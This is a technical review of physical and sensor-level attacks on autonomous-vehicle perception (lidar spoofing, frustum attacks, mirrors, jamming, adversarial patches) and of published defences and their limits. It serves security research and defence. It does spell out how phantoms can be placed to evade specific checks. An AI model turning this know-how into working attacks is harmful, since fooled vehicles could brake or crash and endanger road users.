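Creating a phantom object is harder for an attacker who can reach only one sensor if the system expects its sensors to agree. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated a black-box lidar spoofing attack that adds the points of a false car without regard to the camera image. Earlier work had found this attack effective against systems that use only lidar, but it generally succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against AVOD, Frustum PointNet and a related detector. These detectors rejected the points because the camera image contained no car there.

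EPNet was the exception. Nearly 40 per cent of its detections on normal data were phantoms, and Hallyburton and colleagues think this is why it also detected the attacker's fake objects. A detector's false alarm rate in ordinary driving may therefore be a useful early sign of how easily an attacker can add objects.

Late fusion can give one sensor much more influence than another. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined EagerMOT, a tracker that combines 3D lidar detections with 2D camera detections. Random errors of around 100 pixels in the camera boxes barely changed its results, while random errors of half a metre in the lidar detections made them much worse. Tracking with the lidar alone performed within 8.5 per cent of tracking with both sensors. An attacker who controls the lidar can therefore disrupt this system far more than one who controls only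 the camera.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested two attacks on Apollo 7.0 with camera-lidar fusion in CARLA, a driving simulator. They assumed that the attacker had compromised the lidar itself, for example through a malicious software update or a tampered part. This attacker can change the distances that the lidar reports, but cannot alter anything outside it and does not know which other sensors the car has. When they added a false object, the car braked hard on an empty road. When they replayed recent lidar data in reverse order, it drove into a stopped car, even though the unaltered camera had a clear view of that car.

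They also ran the attacks on recorded scenes from KITTI and from nuScenes, a similar public collection. With lidar alone, the added object made 97 per cent of KITTI scenes and all nuScenes scenes unsafe. With camera-lidar fusion, it made 56 per cent of KITTI scenes and 36 per cent of nuScenes scenes unsafe.

These figures are far above the 5 per cent in the earlier spoofing tests, partly because an attacker inside the lidar has much more control than one who sends false signals from outside. EagerMOT can also maintain an object on lidar evidence alone, which the detectors in the earlier tests mostly did not. The later work also counts whole scenes, so a phantom that appears for only part of a scene can count as a success. Whether fusion "stops lidar spoofing" therefore depends on the attacker's access, the fusion design and how success is counted.

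### False points in line with a real car

Simple spoofing has a low success rate because the camera contradicts the lidar. Hallyburton and colleagues designed the frustum attack to avoid this contradiction. A single image gives an object's direction but not its distance. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide at 20 metres fills the same width of the image as an object 3.6 metres wide at 40 metres. The camera's box around the car therefore fits anything inside a frustum, a region shaped like a pyramid with its tip cut off, which widens with distance from the camera. If the attacker puts false lidar points inside this region, in front of the real car or behind it, the camera's detection of the real car appears to confirm them.

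The attack violates the assumption that if two sensors agree on an object's direction, they are detecting the same object. It is black-box and needs only the lidar and the rough position of a real vehicle.

Some detectors, such as Frustum PointNet, allow only one 3D object per camera box. If such a detector chooses the false points, it reports a false object and misses the real car. In one example, the attack made a car 25 metres away appear 7 metres further back, although the false cluster had less than a tenth as many points as the real car.

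Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million attacks on seven detectors, four of which used camera-lidar fusion. For every vehicle that a detector had found in the KITTI validation scenes, they varied the number of false points and their distance from the vehicle. For nearly every vehicle 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination produced a phantom. With every detector except EPNet, about half of the vehicles at 35 metres had at least one combination that made the detector miss them.

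A car counts as vulnerable in both figures if one combination works, even if 1,000 others fail, so neither figure is a bypass rate. Hallyburton and colleagues think one choice of settings could work across many detectors, but they had not yet tested this directly.

The frustum attack also got past several published checks, including ones that look for laser beams passing through a supposedly solid object. LIFE, a check that compares camera and lidar data, seems unlikely to detect the attack either, because it projects the lidar data onto the camera image before comparing them, which removes the distance information that would expose the attack. Hallyburton and colleagues based this argument on LIFE's design and did not run the attack against it. LIFE's designers had already reported that it could not detect false objects behind or very close to real ones.

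A phantom object in one frame rarely affects driving, so the researchers also attacked a tracker. In a simulated intersection, they moved the false points a little with each frame, so that a car waiting 35 metres away seemed to accelerate towards the vehicle. The tracker accepted eight of ten false positions over two seconds and then predicted a collision about one second ahead. In a highway scene, one second of false positions made a car ahead appear to pull away, although its distance was constant. A vehicle with adaptive cruise control would speed up towards it.

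Jia and colleagues had already shown that a few false detections can hijack a camera track. The frustum attack does something similar while a second sensor still supports the track.

There is less evidence from complete systems. Hallyburton and colleagues recorded simulated sensor data, added the false points, ran Apollo on the result and replayed its commands in the simulator. Apollo made an emergency stop for a phantom object in front of a real car. But the recorded sensor data did not change when Apollo's car moved differently, so the test was not fully closed-loop. In physical tests, a spoofer placed behind a real car could move the false points nearer or further away, but the lidar under attack was stationary. An attacker on the road would have to keep aiming at a moving sensor, which nobody had fully demonstrated at the time.

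### Mirrors, and disagreement without an attacker

A lidar calculates distance on the assumption that each laser pulse travels straight to an object and straight back. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary mirrors can break this assumption. If a mirror reflects the pulse to a second object and back, the lidar places that object behind the mirror, where nothing exists. If the mirror deflects the pulse away from a real obstacle, the obstacle disappears from the point cloud. Because the attacker sends no signal, a check that looks for foreign laser pulses can't detect the attack.

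A real traffic cone disappeared from the lidar data in every arrangement that Yahia and colleagues tried. In the phantom tests, a car running Autoware.AI approached the mirrors at 8 km/h under its own control. Its lidar detector classified the reflection as a vehicle with up to 74 per cent confidence, and the car stopped. In simulation, the car made an emergency stop for such a phantom and the car behind hit it.

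These tests covered lidar detection, not fusion. Yahia and colleagues propose a monitor that raises an alarm when only the camera or only the lidar reports an object, but they describe it only as a concept. The camera may not always disagree with the lidar, because a mirror also reflects visible light and so could be a common cause of errors in both sensors. A mirror that stands between the car and a cone also blocks the view of a camera mounted near the lidar. A camera might also detect the reflected object in the mirror, in the same direction as the lidar's phantom.

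Even when the camera disagrees with the lidar, the cause may not be an attack. Glass windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies reflect laser pulses in the same way as an attacker's mirror. Both sensors also miss some objects in normal use. If camera and lidar each miss 1 per cent of objects independently, they disagree on about 2 per cent of real objects. With 20 objects in view, at least one disagreement occurs in about a third of frames, or more than three times a second at ten frames a second.

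A usable monitor therefore has to respond only to disagreements that last. This filters out random misses but not false reflections from a shop window, which can last as long as the car is in the right position. An attacker's mirror does the same thing. If engineers loosen the monitor until shop windows no longer trigger it, it will probably miss the mirror as well.

One remedy is to add a sensor that is likely to fail for different reasons. Yahia and colleagues mounted a thermal camera on their test car. In its images, the spot where the lidar showed a phantom vehicle was the same temperature as the surrounding ground, and the mirror that hid the cone appeared as a cool rectangle on the warm road. But thermal cameras have lower resolution than ordinary ones, and the contrast fades in hot weather.

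### Monitoring disagreement and fusing tracks

In their work on compromised lidars, Hallyburton and colleagues built and tested two defences. The simpler one, a data-asymmetry monitor, responds to lasting disagreement between the sensors. It uses a running score of the type many trackers already keep for each track, *L* = ln(*P*<sub>real</sub> / *P*<sub>false</sub>), where *P*<sub>real</sub> is the probability that the track is real and *P*<sub>false</sub> the probability that it is false. A matching detection raises the score. A missed detection changes it by ln(1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>), where *P*<sub>D</sub> is the probability that the sensor would have detected a real object.

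A single score can hide a disagreement between sensors. Suppose an attacker's phantom matches the tracker's prediction so well that each lidar detection adds 3 to the score. The camera should detect 90 per cent of real objects but finds nothing, which subtracts 2.3 per frame. The score still rises by 0.7 per frame, from 0 to 7 after ten frames. A score of 7 corresponds to a 99.9 per cent probability that the object is real, although the camera has never detected it.

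The monitor therefore also keeps a separate score for each sensor. In this example the lidar's score is +30 and the camera's is −23 after ten frames. When the gap between them exceeds a set limit, the monitor marks the track as invalid. But the frustum attack keeps the gap small, because the camera's detection of the real car raises the camera's score for the phantom too.

The other defence, track-to-track fusion, removes the ambiguity about distance. A neural network uses cues in the camera image, such as an object's apparent size, to estimate how far away each object is. The camera and the lidar each have their own tracker, and the system combines only finished tracks that match in 3D. A phantom 15 metres behind a real car no longer matches the camera's track of that car, so the system rejects the phantom.

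Hallyburton and colleagues ran five attacks on each design in 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes. They called a scene unsafe if the attack increased the number of frames in which the vehicle's view of its surroundings broke a set of safe-distance rules. The table covers four of the attacks. In columns with two figures, the first is for KITTI and the second for nuScenes.

| Design | Unsafe scenes: false object added | Unsafe scenes: lidar data replayed in reverse | Unsafe scenes: real object moved along the line of sight | Real object removed: extra missed tracks per frame (KITTI) |
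|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 97% / 100% | 36% / 32% | 65% / 67% | 0.49 |
| Camera-lidar fusion | 56% / 36% | 44% / 23% | 60% / 57% | 0.06 |
| Fusion with data-asymmetry monitor | 25% / 22% | 17% / 14% | 35% / 41% | 0.42 |
| Track-to-track fusion | 3% / 2% | 14% / 2% | 0% / 1% | 0.43 |

Hallyburton and colleagues claim that the monitor reduces the success of false-positive attacks to under 20 per cent, and that track-to-track fusion reduces safety-critical incidents to under 5 per cent across all attacks. Their detailed results are less favourable. With the monitor, an added object still made 25 and 22 per cent of scenes unsafe. With track-to-track fusion, replaying lidar data in reverse made 14 per cent of KITTI scenes unsafe, and replaying it in the original order made 8 per cent unsafe. Both replay results exceed the claimed 5 per cent, although they are imprecise because they represent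 only five and three scenes. Even the best result, no unsafe scenes out of 36, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent.

Track-to-track fusion is nonetheless a strong defence against the frustum attack. On nuScenes it cut the share of unsafe scenes from 57 to 1 per cent, while the monitor left 41 per cent unsafe. The designs would lead one to expect this, since only track-to-track fusion checks the distance.

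The more serious problem is that a scene was scored as unsafe only if the vehicle perceived a danger that did not exist. Failing to notice a real danger did not change the score, so the "safety-critical incidents" do not include missed objects that could cause a collision.

Both defences make it easier for an attacker to hide real objects, as the last column of the table shows. When the attacker removed a real object from the lidar data, ordinary fusion lost only 0.06 extra tracks per frame, because the camera still supported the object. With either defence, the figure was about seven times as high, almost the same as with no camera. Both defences treat an object as fake and delete it if only one sensor supports it. In effect, they replace a rule that keeps an object if either sensor reports it with one that requires both, which reduces phantoms but increases misses, as the arithmetic predicts.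 Hallyburton and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence can tell an added object from a removed one, and they list the missed tracks as a problem for future work.

They did not try an adaptive attack. Their attacker used fixed settings with little tuning, and they note that tuning before or during the attack could make it more effective. Track-to-track fusion also had an advantage because its designers built it specifically to defeat the frustum attack.

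An attacker who knew about it might look for how inaccurate the camera's distance estimate can be. If that estimate is typically wrong by 10 per cent, the system has to accept a mismatch of about 4 metres at 40 metres, and a false position within that margin would pass. The margin shrinks as the car gets closer, which limits the harm. An attacker who wants a collision would not need such precision, because removing a real object from the lidar data is enough to make either defence delete it.

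## Physical plausibility checks on lidar detections

A lidar's own data can expose a phantom object without a second sensor. A laser pulse travels in a straight line until it hits something solid, so a real car should cast a shadow, a region behind it with few or no points. False points block nothing, so most pulses pass through a sparse phantom and return from the road or buildings behind it. Checks that look for these pulses assume that an attacker can falsify only a small share of the lidar's beams.

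### Why detectors accept sparse phantoms

A car 5 to 8 metres ahead normally returns about 2,000 lidar points, but an early white-box attack fooled Apollo 2.5 with 60 spoofed points. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that, in its experiments, spoofed points not optimised for the detector never produced a phantom object in Apollo.

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) looked for the weakness behind this attack. A real car can have few points because it is far away or mostly hidden by another object. Detectors have to recognise such cars, but they do not learn that a nearby car in plain view can't have so few points. Sun and colleagues placed the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI 5 to 8 metres in front of the vehicle, with nothing in between. All three detectors they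 tried, including Apollo 5.0, still reported every car, and the confidence almost always changed by less than a tenth. The result was the same for 100 cars originally more than 30 metres away.

An attacker can therefore imitate a hidden or distant car without knowing anything about the detector. In digital tests on about 15,000 KITTI point clouds, this black-box attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against all three detectors when it used more than 60 points.

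### CARLO's two ratios

Sun and colleagues built CARLO, a check that tests every box the detector reports as a vehicle. It uses two ratios, one accurate but slow and the other fast but less reliable.

The accurate one is the free-space ratio. CARLO divides the box into cubes 25 centimetres wide and traces each laser beam from the lidar to the point where it stopped. Any cube that a beam crosses must be empty. The ratio is

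*f* = empty cubes in the box / all cubes in the box.

Suppose the box around a detected car contains 700 cubes. If the car is real, the beams stop at its bodywork and might cross only 100 cubes, a ratio of 0.14. If the car is a sparse phantom, they might cross 560, a ratio of 0.80. In Sun and colleagues' data, the ratios for real and fake cars did not overlap, even when the detector had drawn the boxes slightly out of place. But tracing the beams took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, the entire interval between frames at ten frames a second.

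The fast one is the laser-penetration ratio. It uses the lidar points in the frustum that runs from the sensor through the box and beyond:

*g* = points behind the box / all points in the frustum.

Suppose the frustum contains 200 points. With a real car, perhaps 10 of them lie behind the box, from beams that passed through a window or just missed a corner, so *g* is 0.05. With a spoofed car, 140 might lie behind it, so *g* is 0.70. Calculating *g* took about 5 milliseconds per box, but points from the ground make it less reliable, and the ranges of *g* for real and spoofed cars overlapped when the boxes were slightly misplaced.

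CARLO runs the fast test first and uses the slow test only when the result falls between two limits. If the limits were 0.2 and 0.5, it would accept the car at 0.05, reject the one at 0.70 and send a box at 0.35 to the slow test. The average time was 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle, which implies that only about one vehicle in 30 needed the slow test. However, a frame with ten borderline boxes would take about a second if the system processed them one after another.

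CARLO cut the attack's success rate from over 95 per cent to below 9.5 per cent when the attacker used the full 200 false points, and from about 80 to 5.5 per cent on average across all attack strengths. It reduced the older white-box attack's success rate even further, from over 95 to below 5 per cent, partly because that attack tended to place its points slightly too high, where they were isolated from everything else.

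CARLO rarely rejected real cars. At least 99.5 per cent of the boxes it rejected were fake, and the real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. This percentage depends on how many fakes the test contained, so it is not a false alarm rate. If each scene contained one phantom, CARLO wrongly rejected at most about one real car in 200 scenes, or one every 20 seconds at ten frames a second. Sun and colleagues argue that cars so far away do not affect immediate driving decisions. That is reasonable in a city, but a vehicle at 100 km/h needs about 64 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared.

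The second design builds the physics into the detector. It views the point cloud from the lidar's position, where the points of a sparse phantom are mixed with those of the background, and scores each point on whether it belongs to a vehicle. A 3D detector then uses these scores. This reduced the average attack success rate further, to 2.3 per cent, but it requires retraining, and the new detectors were slightly less accurate on real cars. CARLO, by contrast, slightly improved accuracy, because it also removed some false detections that no attack had caused, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle.

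### How far the adaptive attack tests CARLO

Sun and colleagues also attacked CARLO with full knowledge of how it works. An attacker who can add only a few false points can hardly change the amount of empty space inside a phantom, but might make the detector draw a smaller box, which would lower the free-space ratio. They used an optimisation program to look for false points that both fooled Apollo's detector and shrank the box. The attack failed because the program could only turn and shift all the points together, which barely changes the size of the box.

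This test was narrow because it explored only one way of lowering one of the two ratios and never changed the pattern of the points. It also ignored the attacks that already worked. The 5.5 per cent that got past CARLO succeeded because the detector's box fitted the phantom badly. Sun and colleagues say that these errors occur at random and would therefore be hard to exploit, but they do not report repeating the successful attacks to see whether they worked again.

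The frustum attack can get past checks of this kind by putting a phantom behind a real car, where few beams reach and so few can pass through the phantom. CARLO counts the beams that pass through a box, but does not check whether the lidar could have measured points in another car's shadow.

The underlying idea is better supported by evidence than this particular check. As long as an attacker can falsify at most 200 beams and a nearby car blocks 2,000, most beams will pass through a phantom car, whatever the pattern of its points. But researchers had already increased the number of points they could spoof from 10 to 100 and then 200. Sun and colleagues concede that a detector could not distinguish a phantom of around 1,500 points from a real car, and say that braking would then be the safer choice.

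### The shadow behind a phantom

Fake pedestrians are harder to guard against because real pedestrians return fewer lidar points. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) counted the points on labelled objects in KITTI, a dataset recorded with a 64-beam lidar.

| Distance from the lidar | Average points on a car | Average points on a pedestrian | Points on a 2 m × 2 m patch of empty ground |
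|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 | 859 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 | 288 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 99 | 196 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 | 103 |

An attacker who can fake 200 lidar points can supply only a tenth of the points expected from a car at 5 to 10 metres, but almost all of those expected from a pedestrian at 10 to 15 metres. Hau and colleagues found that CARLO, which relies on the size and density of vehicles, did not work well for pedestrians and cyclists.

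Their own check, Shadow-Catcher, looks at the ground behind the object. For an object of height *h* whose far side is at distance *d* from a lidar mounted at height *H*, the shadow has length

*l* = *d* × *h* / (*H* − *h*).

With the lidar 2 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres high and 8 metres away casts a shadow 24 metres long, and a child 1 metre tall at the same distance casts one of 8 metres. Hau and colleagues marked the shadows in 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found one for 597 of 607 objects, but for only 41 of 45 pedestrians. A person standing right in front of a parked car, for instance, has no separate shadow.

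Shadow-Catcher examines the 20 centimetres above the ground in the region where the shadow should be. Real shadows contain a few stray points, especially near the edges, so the check gives each point a weight. The weight is highest just behind the object and on the centre line of the shadow, and falls exponentially towards the far end and the sides. The check averages the weights, rescales the average to a score between 0 and 1, and flags the shadow as anomalous if the score exceeds 0.2.

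In tests with phantom cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead, the check flagged 94 per cent of the phantoms and wrongly flagged 6.9 per cent of the real objects. If these false alarms were independent, about three in four scenes with 20 real objects would contain at least one. The figures may be optimistic, since the tests used hand-labelled boxes rather than a detector's output. Badly fitting boxes let some attacks past CARLO.

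The phantoms that Shadow-Catcher missed were typically in places where the lidar had recorded no ground points even before the attack. An attacker who can choose the location could look for such places, so the 6 per cent average miss rate is a poor estimate of how often a deliberate attack would go undetected.

The check's short range is a larger limitation. Beyond about 10 metres, the ground returns so few points that an attacker with 200 false points could also create a convincing shadow. Hau and colleagues consider 10 metres sufficient because the strongest known attacks placed phantoms closer than that. But a car at 50 km/h needs 16 metres to stop at the braking rate used earlier, so it would brake for a phantom 20 metres ahead before the check became reliable.

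Hau and colleagues recognised that attackers could exploit their check by putting false points in a real object's shadow to make the object look fake. A single point directly behind the object can be enough to trigger the alarm. Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second stage that checks how the points in the shadow cluster. A phantom's shadow usually contains many dense clusters, because the lidar is measuring ordinary ground there, whereas a real object's shadow is mostly empty even after an attacker adds points. If the second stage classifies the object as real, the object stays on the list.

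They tested this stage against an attacker who knew the classifier's decision boundary and could place every false point perfectly. They calculated that such an attacker would need at least 200 points to make a real object look like a phantom. That is also the most they assumed an attacker could spoof, so there is no safety margin. The calculation started from a shadow without clusters, and 86 per cent of real shadows had none. An attacker might need fewer points for the other 14 per cent, which already contained clusters.

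### Shadows without an object

Shadows can also reveal real objects that the detector has missed. CARLO and Shadow-Catcher start from the detector's boxes, so they cannot check an object that has no box. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) describes a method that starts from the shadows instead. The method searches an area 10 metres wide and 30 metres long in front of the vehicle for patches of ground without lidar points, then looks along the line from each patch back to the lidar for whatever blocked the beams. If the points there do not belong to any detected object, the method groups them and reports an unidentified obstacle.

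This approach should work against an object with an altered shape, such as the cone that Cao and colleagues designed, because the cone still blocks the lidar beams. In 7,480 KITTI scenes, the method matched 98.4 per cent of 10,426 labelled objects to their shadows. Its false-positive rate was 11.9 per cent, but many of the false positives were real but unlabelled objects, such as road dividers and traffic lights. Its estimates of the distance to an obstacle were off by 1.8 metres on average.

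Hau and colleagues simulated successful attacks by deleting these objects from the list of labels, without applying an attacker's disturbance to any of them. They also assumed that an attacker would leave the shadow unchanged. The 98.4 per cent therefore measures how well the method finds ordinary objects. The method was also far too slow for driving, taking 36.5 seconds per scene.

The method can only locate an obstacle that still has some lidar points on it. A physical removal attack takes those points away by using false laser signals to make the lidar lose its true returns from one direction. *You Can't See Me* (2022) proposes two checks against this attack, both of which look for the gap it leaves in the point cloud:

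- Fake shadow detection extends the earlier shadow methods. If more than about 15 cubic metres of shadow remain unexplained, it reports a removal attack.
- Azimuth-based detection sorts all the points by their horizontal direction and looks for a gap of more than 1 degree with no points at any height. At 20 metres, 1 degree is about 35 centimetres.

According to *You Can't See Me*, fake shadow detection is accurate but requires a lot of computation. The azimuth check is much simpler and also performs well, but it can't detect false objects or attacks that only shift an object's points, because neither leaves an empty sector. It also assumes complete removal. A few surviving points could split a wide gap into several narrow ones, so tests should include partial removals.

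The 15-cubic-metre threshold comes from experiments with vehicles, and a pedestrian missing from the lidar data would leave a smaller shadow. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would also flag more harmless gaps, such as those left when a wet road reflects the pulses away. Even a correct alarm gives only the direction of the gap, not whether an object is there or how far away it is.

### Fitting a car to a camera's box

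Lidar can also test a 3D box that a detector has derived from a camera image. The energy-based check by Vivekanandan and colleagues scores how badly such a box disagrees with the lidar points, the outline in the image and the ground. Its "energy" is a weighted sum of these four mismatches:

*E* = *α*₀*E*<sub>outline</sub> + *α*₁*E*<sub>shape</sub> + *α*₂*E*<sub>height</sub> + *α*₃*E*<sub>tilt</sub>.

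The check first tests height and tilt, which take little computation. The height score is the square of the distance in metres between the bottom of the box and the ground. The tilt score is (1 − cos *θ*)², where *θ* is the angle between the box's vertical axis and a line perpendicular to the ground. If the threshold of 0.5 applies to each score separately, the tests are lenient, because a box passes if it floats less than 0.7 metres above the ground and leans by less than about 73 degrees.

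For boxes that pass, the check adjusts the position and shape of a model car in two rounds to minimise the total mismatch. The first round finds the car shape that best fits the lidar points. A lorry that the detector has mistaken for a car may fit well enough to pass, so the second round puts more weight on contact with the ground. This should worsen a false match's fit to the lidar points but hardly change a real car's.

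These rules can also reject real cars. The check treats the ground as a single flat plane. If the road begins to climb at 4 per cent just ahead of the vehicle, a car 30 metres away could be 1.2 metres above that plane. Its height score would be 1.44, almost three times the threshold. Vivekanandan and colleagues found real cars that the check rejected because movement or sensor noise had distorted the lidar points.

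They chose the threshold using boxes that they had shifted at random, including some lifted off the ground to imitate an attack. The check then reduced phantoms on KITTI, but nobody had designed those phantoms to fit a car's shape and stand on the road. An attacker who knew the four scores would try to create phantoms that did both. The check took an average of 680 milliseconds per sample without parallel processing. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 metres in that time.

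### Newer lidars and jamming

Sun and colleagues measured the limit of 200 false points on a Velodyne VLP-16, a lidar from 2016, and Hau and colleagues adopted that limit for Shadow-Catcher. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of 19 physical attacks on lidar perception, classes the VLP-16 as first-generation. The survey lists random pulse timing and pulse fingerprinting among the security features of newer sensors. Random timing varies when the lidar fires, and fingerprinting gives its pulses a pattern that it can recognise when they return.

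Manufacturers introduced these features mainly to prevent interference between lidars, but the features also undermine the early attacks' assumption that a spoofer can predict when the lidar will fire. The spoofer needs to know this because it controls the apparent distance of a false point through the delay of its signal. An error of 20 nanoseconds moves the point by 3 metres, so a carefully shaped phantom car is much harder to create on a lidar with unpredictable timing.

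Jamming does not need such precision, because the attacker floods the sensor with pulses until the points in the affected directions become almost random. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that neither random timing nor fingerprinting prevents serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian in the road. These newer protections may therefore reduce the threat from phantoms more than the threat from missed objects. CARLO and Shadow-Catcher also address phantoms and cannot restore missed objects.

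Jamming is easy to notice. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that it typically causes an abrupt change in point density and that its effects stop when the signal does. But detecting jamming does not recover the missing objects. Yoshida and colleagues tested two filters that remove isolated points from jammed data. The filters removed some noise but did not restore any object's shape.

Their own defence uses data that a lidar normally throws away. For each beam, the sensor records how the intensity of the returning light changes over time, then keeps only a peak, usually the strongest. Under jamming, the peak it keeps is generally one of the attacker's pulses, but the weaker true reflection is still in the recording. Many modern lidars also fire several lasers at once. The attacker's light reaches all the receivers in the same pattern, while the true reflections differ from beam to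 beam because the beams hit different things. A neural network uses these differences to mark the attacker's pulses, which the system removes before selecting the peaks.

In simulated jamming of nuScenes data, about 3 per cent of points were within half a metre of their true position without the defence. With the defence, this rose to 86 per cent when five lasers fired together and 68 per cent when they fired one at a time. A simpler method, subtracting the average signal of the five receivers, achieved 38 per cent.

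Yoshida and colleagues also tested a real lidar, which they had developed with a manufacturer to output the full recordings. They trained the network only on simulated data. With the best object detector, the system recovered 92 per cent of the vehicles that jamming had erased in static scenes, and 73 per cent while driving at up to 30.5 km/h. They had no comparable driving data without jamming, so some of the remaining 27 per cent may be vehicles the detector would have missed anyway.

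This is strong evidence that a jammed lidar still receives useful information. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could not destroy that information, because the real-world tests reproduced one known type of jamming and did not adapt it to the defence. The network ran at about 32 frames a second, which is fast enough for driving, but on a powerful desktop graphics card. A vehicle would also need a lidar that outputs its full recordings.

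The limit of 200 points applies only to an attacker who sends signals from outside the lidar. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* considers malware inside the lidar, which could in principle add a phantom car with all 2,000 points and remove the ground points behind it. The phantom car would then pass both CARLO and Shadow-Catcher.

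## Checking that an object moves as its class should

A phantom object that looks realistic in one lidar sweep may behave implausibly over several. It may appear from nowhere, or move as fast as motorway traffic even though the detector classifies it as a pedestrian. The tracker estimates the object's movement but does not check whether it suits the object's class. Several published methods add this check. They assume that an attacker who can change how an object looks cannot also control how it seems to move.

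### Predicting where objects should be

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents 3D-TC2, a check designed to detect phantom objects created by lidar spoofing. A neural network reads the previous 20 sweeps, about one second of data, and predicts what the current sweep should contain. The prediction is a map seen from above, with each cell labelled as vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other or background. An ordinary detector separately finds boxes in the current sweep. The check lays each box over the map and finds the most common label among the cells it covers. If that label differs from the detector's class, the check flags the object. A phantom that has just appeared is missing from the earlier sweeps, so its box should cover mostly background.

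You et al. tested the check on ten driving scenes from nuScenes. They inserted a false object about 8 metres ahead of the vehicle in each of 362 frames, using at most 200 false points, and counted only the false objects that the detector reported. The last column of the table covers real objects, without an attack.

| Object | Phantoms flagged, PointPillars detector | Phantoms flagged, SECOND detector | Cells in real objects' boxes that match their class |
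|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 348 of 353 (99%) | 343 of 349 (98%) | 81–86% |
| Pedestrian | 185 of 325 (57%) | 75 of 158 (47%) | 53–58% |
| Cyclist | 324 of 341 (95%) | 157 of 343 (46%) | 1–10% |

They do not give a false alarm rate, but the last column gives some idea of it. Real cars should usually pass. Real pedestrians match in only slightly more than half of their cells on average, so the check would probably flag many of them. It would flag most real cyclists, so the 95 per cent detection rate for false cyclists may mean only that the check flags cyclists in general.

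The test also used an easy attack, in which each phantom lasted one frame. A tracker that waits for three measurements before it publishes an object would hold back most such phantoms even without the check. If a phantom lasts longer than a second, its false points fill the history the network predicts from. The network may then start to predict the phantom, which would let it pass the check. You et al. left attacks over several frames to future work, so 3D-TC2 has not been tested against an adaptive attack. The frustum attack described earlier made a tracker accept false positions for two seconds, although only in simulation.

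A lack of history isn't proof of an attack either. A child who runs out from behind a parked van has no history, and the check could flag the child as a phantom just when the car most needs to brake. For attacks that hide real objects, You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to notice when an object abruptly vanishes, but not when it has been hidden from the start, like the altered traffic cone that camera and lidar both missed.

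### Inferring the class from the motion

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which addresses a different attack, in which the detector gives a real object the wrong class. For example, the detector might label the car ahead as a person, which could make the vehicle behind brake hard on a motorway.

The check uses only the output of a camera detector and tracker. For each tracked object it reads a sequence of boxes, *b*ᵢ = (*x*, *y*, *h*, *w*), which give the position of the box's centre in the image, its height and its width. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, updates a running summary *g* with each new box:

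*g*ᵢ = *R*(*b*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ₋₁).

From this summary, the network infers a class *c*′. If *c*′ differs from the detector's class *c* once enough frames have arrived, PercepGuard raises an alarm. The network can infer a class without using the object's appearance because boxes for different classes differ in shape and movement. The car ahead has a wide box that stays near the centre of the image, while a pedestrian on the pavement has a tall, narrow box that slides towards the edge as the vehicle approaches.

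The check wrongly flagged 5 per cent of normal tracks in real videos from BDD100K, a public collection of US driving footage, and 8 per cent in footage from the CARLA simulator. The rate depends on the training data. A network trained on CARLA and tested on BDD100K wrongly flagged 17 per cent.

Some false alarms would come from ordinary detector errors. In the Tempe crash, the software changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg several times without any attack. A check like PercepGuard might have reported a mismatch, but the right response was still to brake. Man and colleagues recommend sending the planner a warning rather than an instruction to ignore the object.

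The paper reports that five frames are enough, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But its videos had five frames a second, so five frames covered about one second of movement. A network that received five frames in 0.17 seconds would have much less motion to judge.

### How PercepGuard's designers attacked it

Man and colleagues simulated white-box attacks that place a patch on a car to make the detector classify it as a person. When the attacker did not try to evade PercepGuard, it flagged at least 99.6 per cent of the successful misclassifications. In the adaptive version, the attacker also tried to change the shape and position of the bounding boxes so that their sequence would look like a person's.

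| Adaptive attack | Attempts that fool the detector | Of those, flagged by PercepGuard | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Real video, boxes only* | | | |
| Patch covers 0.2% of the image | 73% | 99% | 0.9% |
| Patch covers 0.9% | 80% | 90% | 7.8% |
| Patch covers 2.1% | 88% | 86% | 12.6% |
| *Simulated video, boxes plus two speeds, largest patch* | | | |
| Attacker controls camera input only | 89% | 99% | 0.6% |
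| Camera and lidar | 90% | 98% | 1.9% |
| Camera and vehicle speed sensor | 90% | 85% | 13.3% |
| All of these | 91% | 73% | 24.8% |

The second half of the table gives results for a version that also receives the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed. Without these inputs, the network cannot distinguish a car that the vehicle is following at 30 mph from a person standing in front of the vehicle while it is stopped, because both stay in the same part of the image. An attacker therefore only has to change a wide box into a tall one. When the input shows that the vehicle is moving at 30 mph, a "person" who stays directly ahead is no longer plausible.

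The vehicle's own speed matters more than the relative speed, which the network can partly estimate from how quickly a box grows or shrinks. Falsifying the speed sensor's readings therefore helps the attacker much more than falsifying the lidar's. Man and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to attack all three inputs in sync, and note that known attacks on speed sensors require the attacker's equipment to be within a few centimetres of the vehicle.

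The fall in the bypass rate from 12.6 to 0.6 per cent probably overstates the benefit of using speeds, because the two figures come from different datasets. The real videos contained five classes, including cars, buses and trucks, while the simulated ones had only vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs, which are easier to tell apart. The false alarm rate was about 8 per cent with or without speeds.

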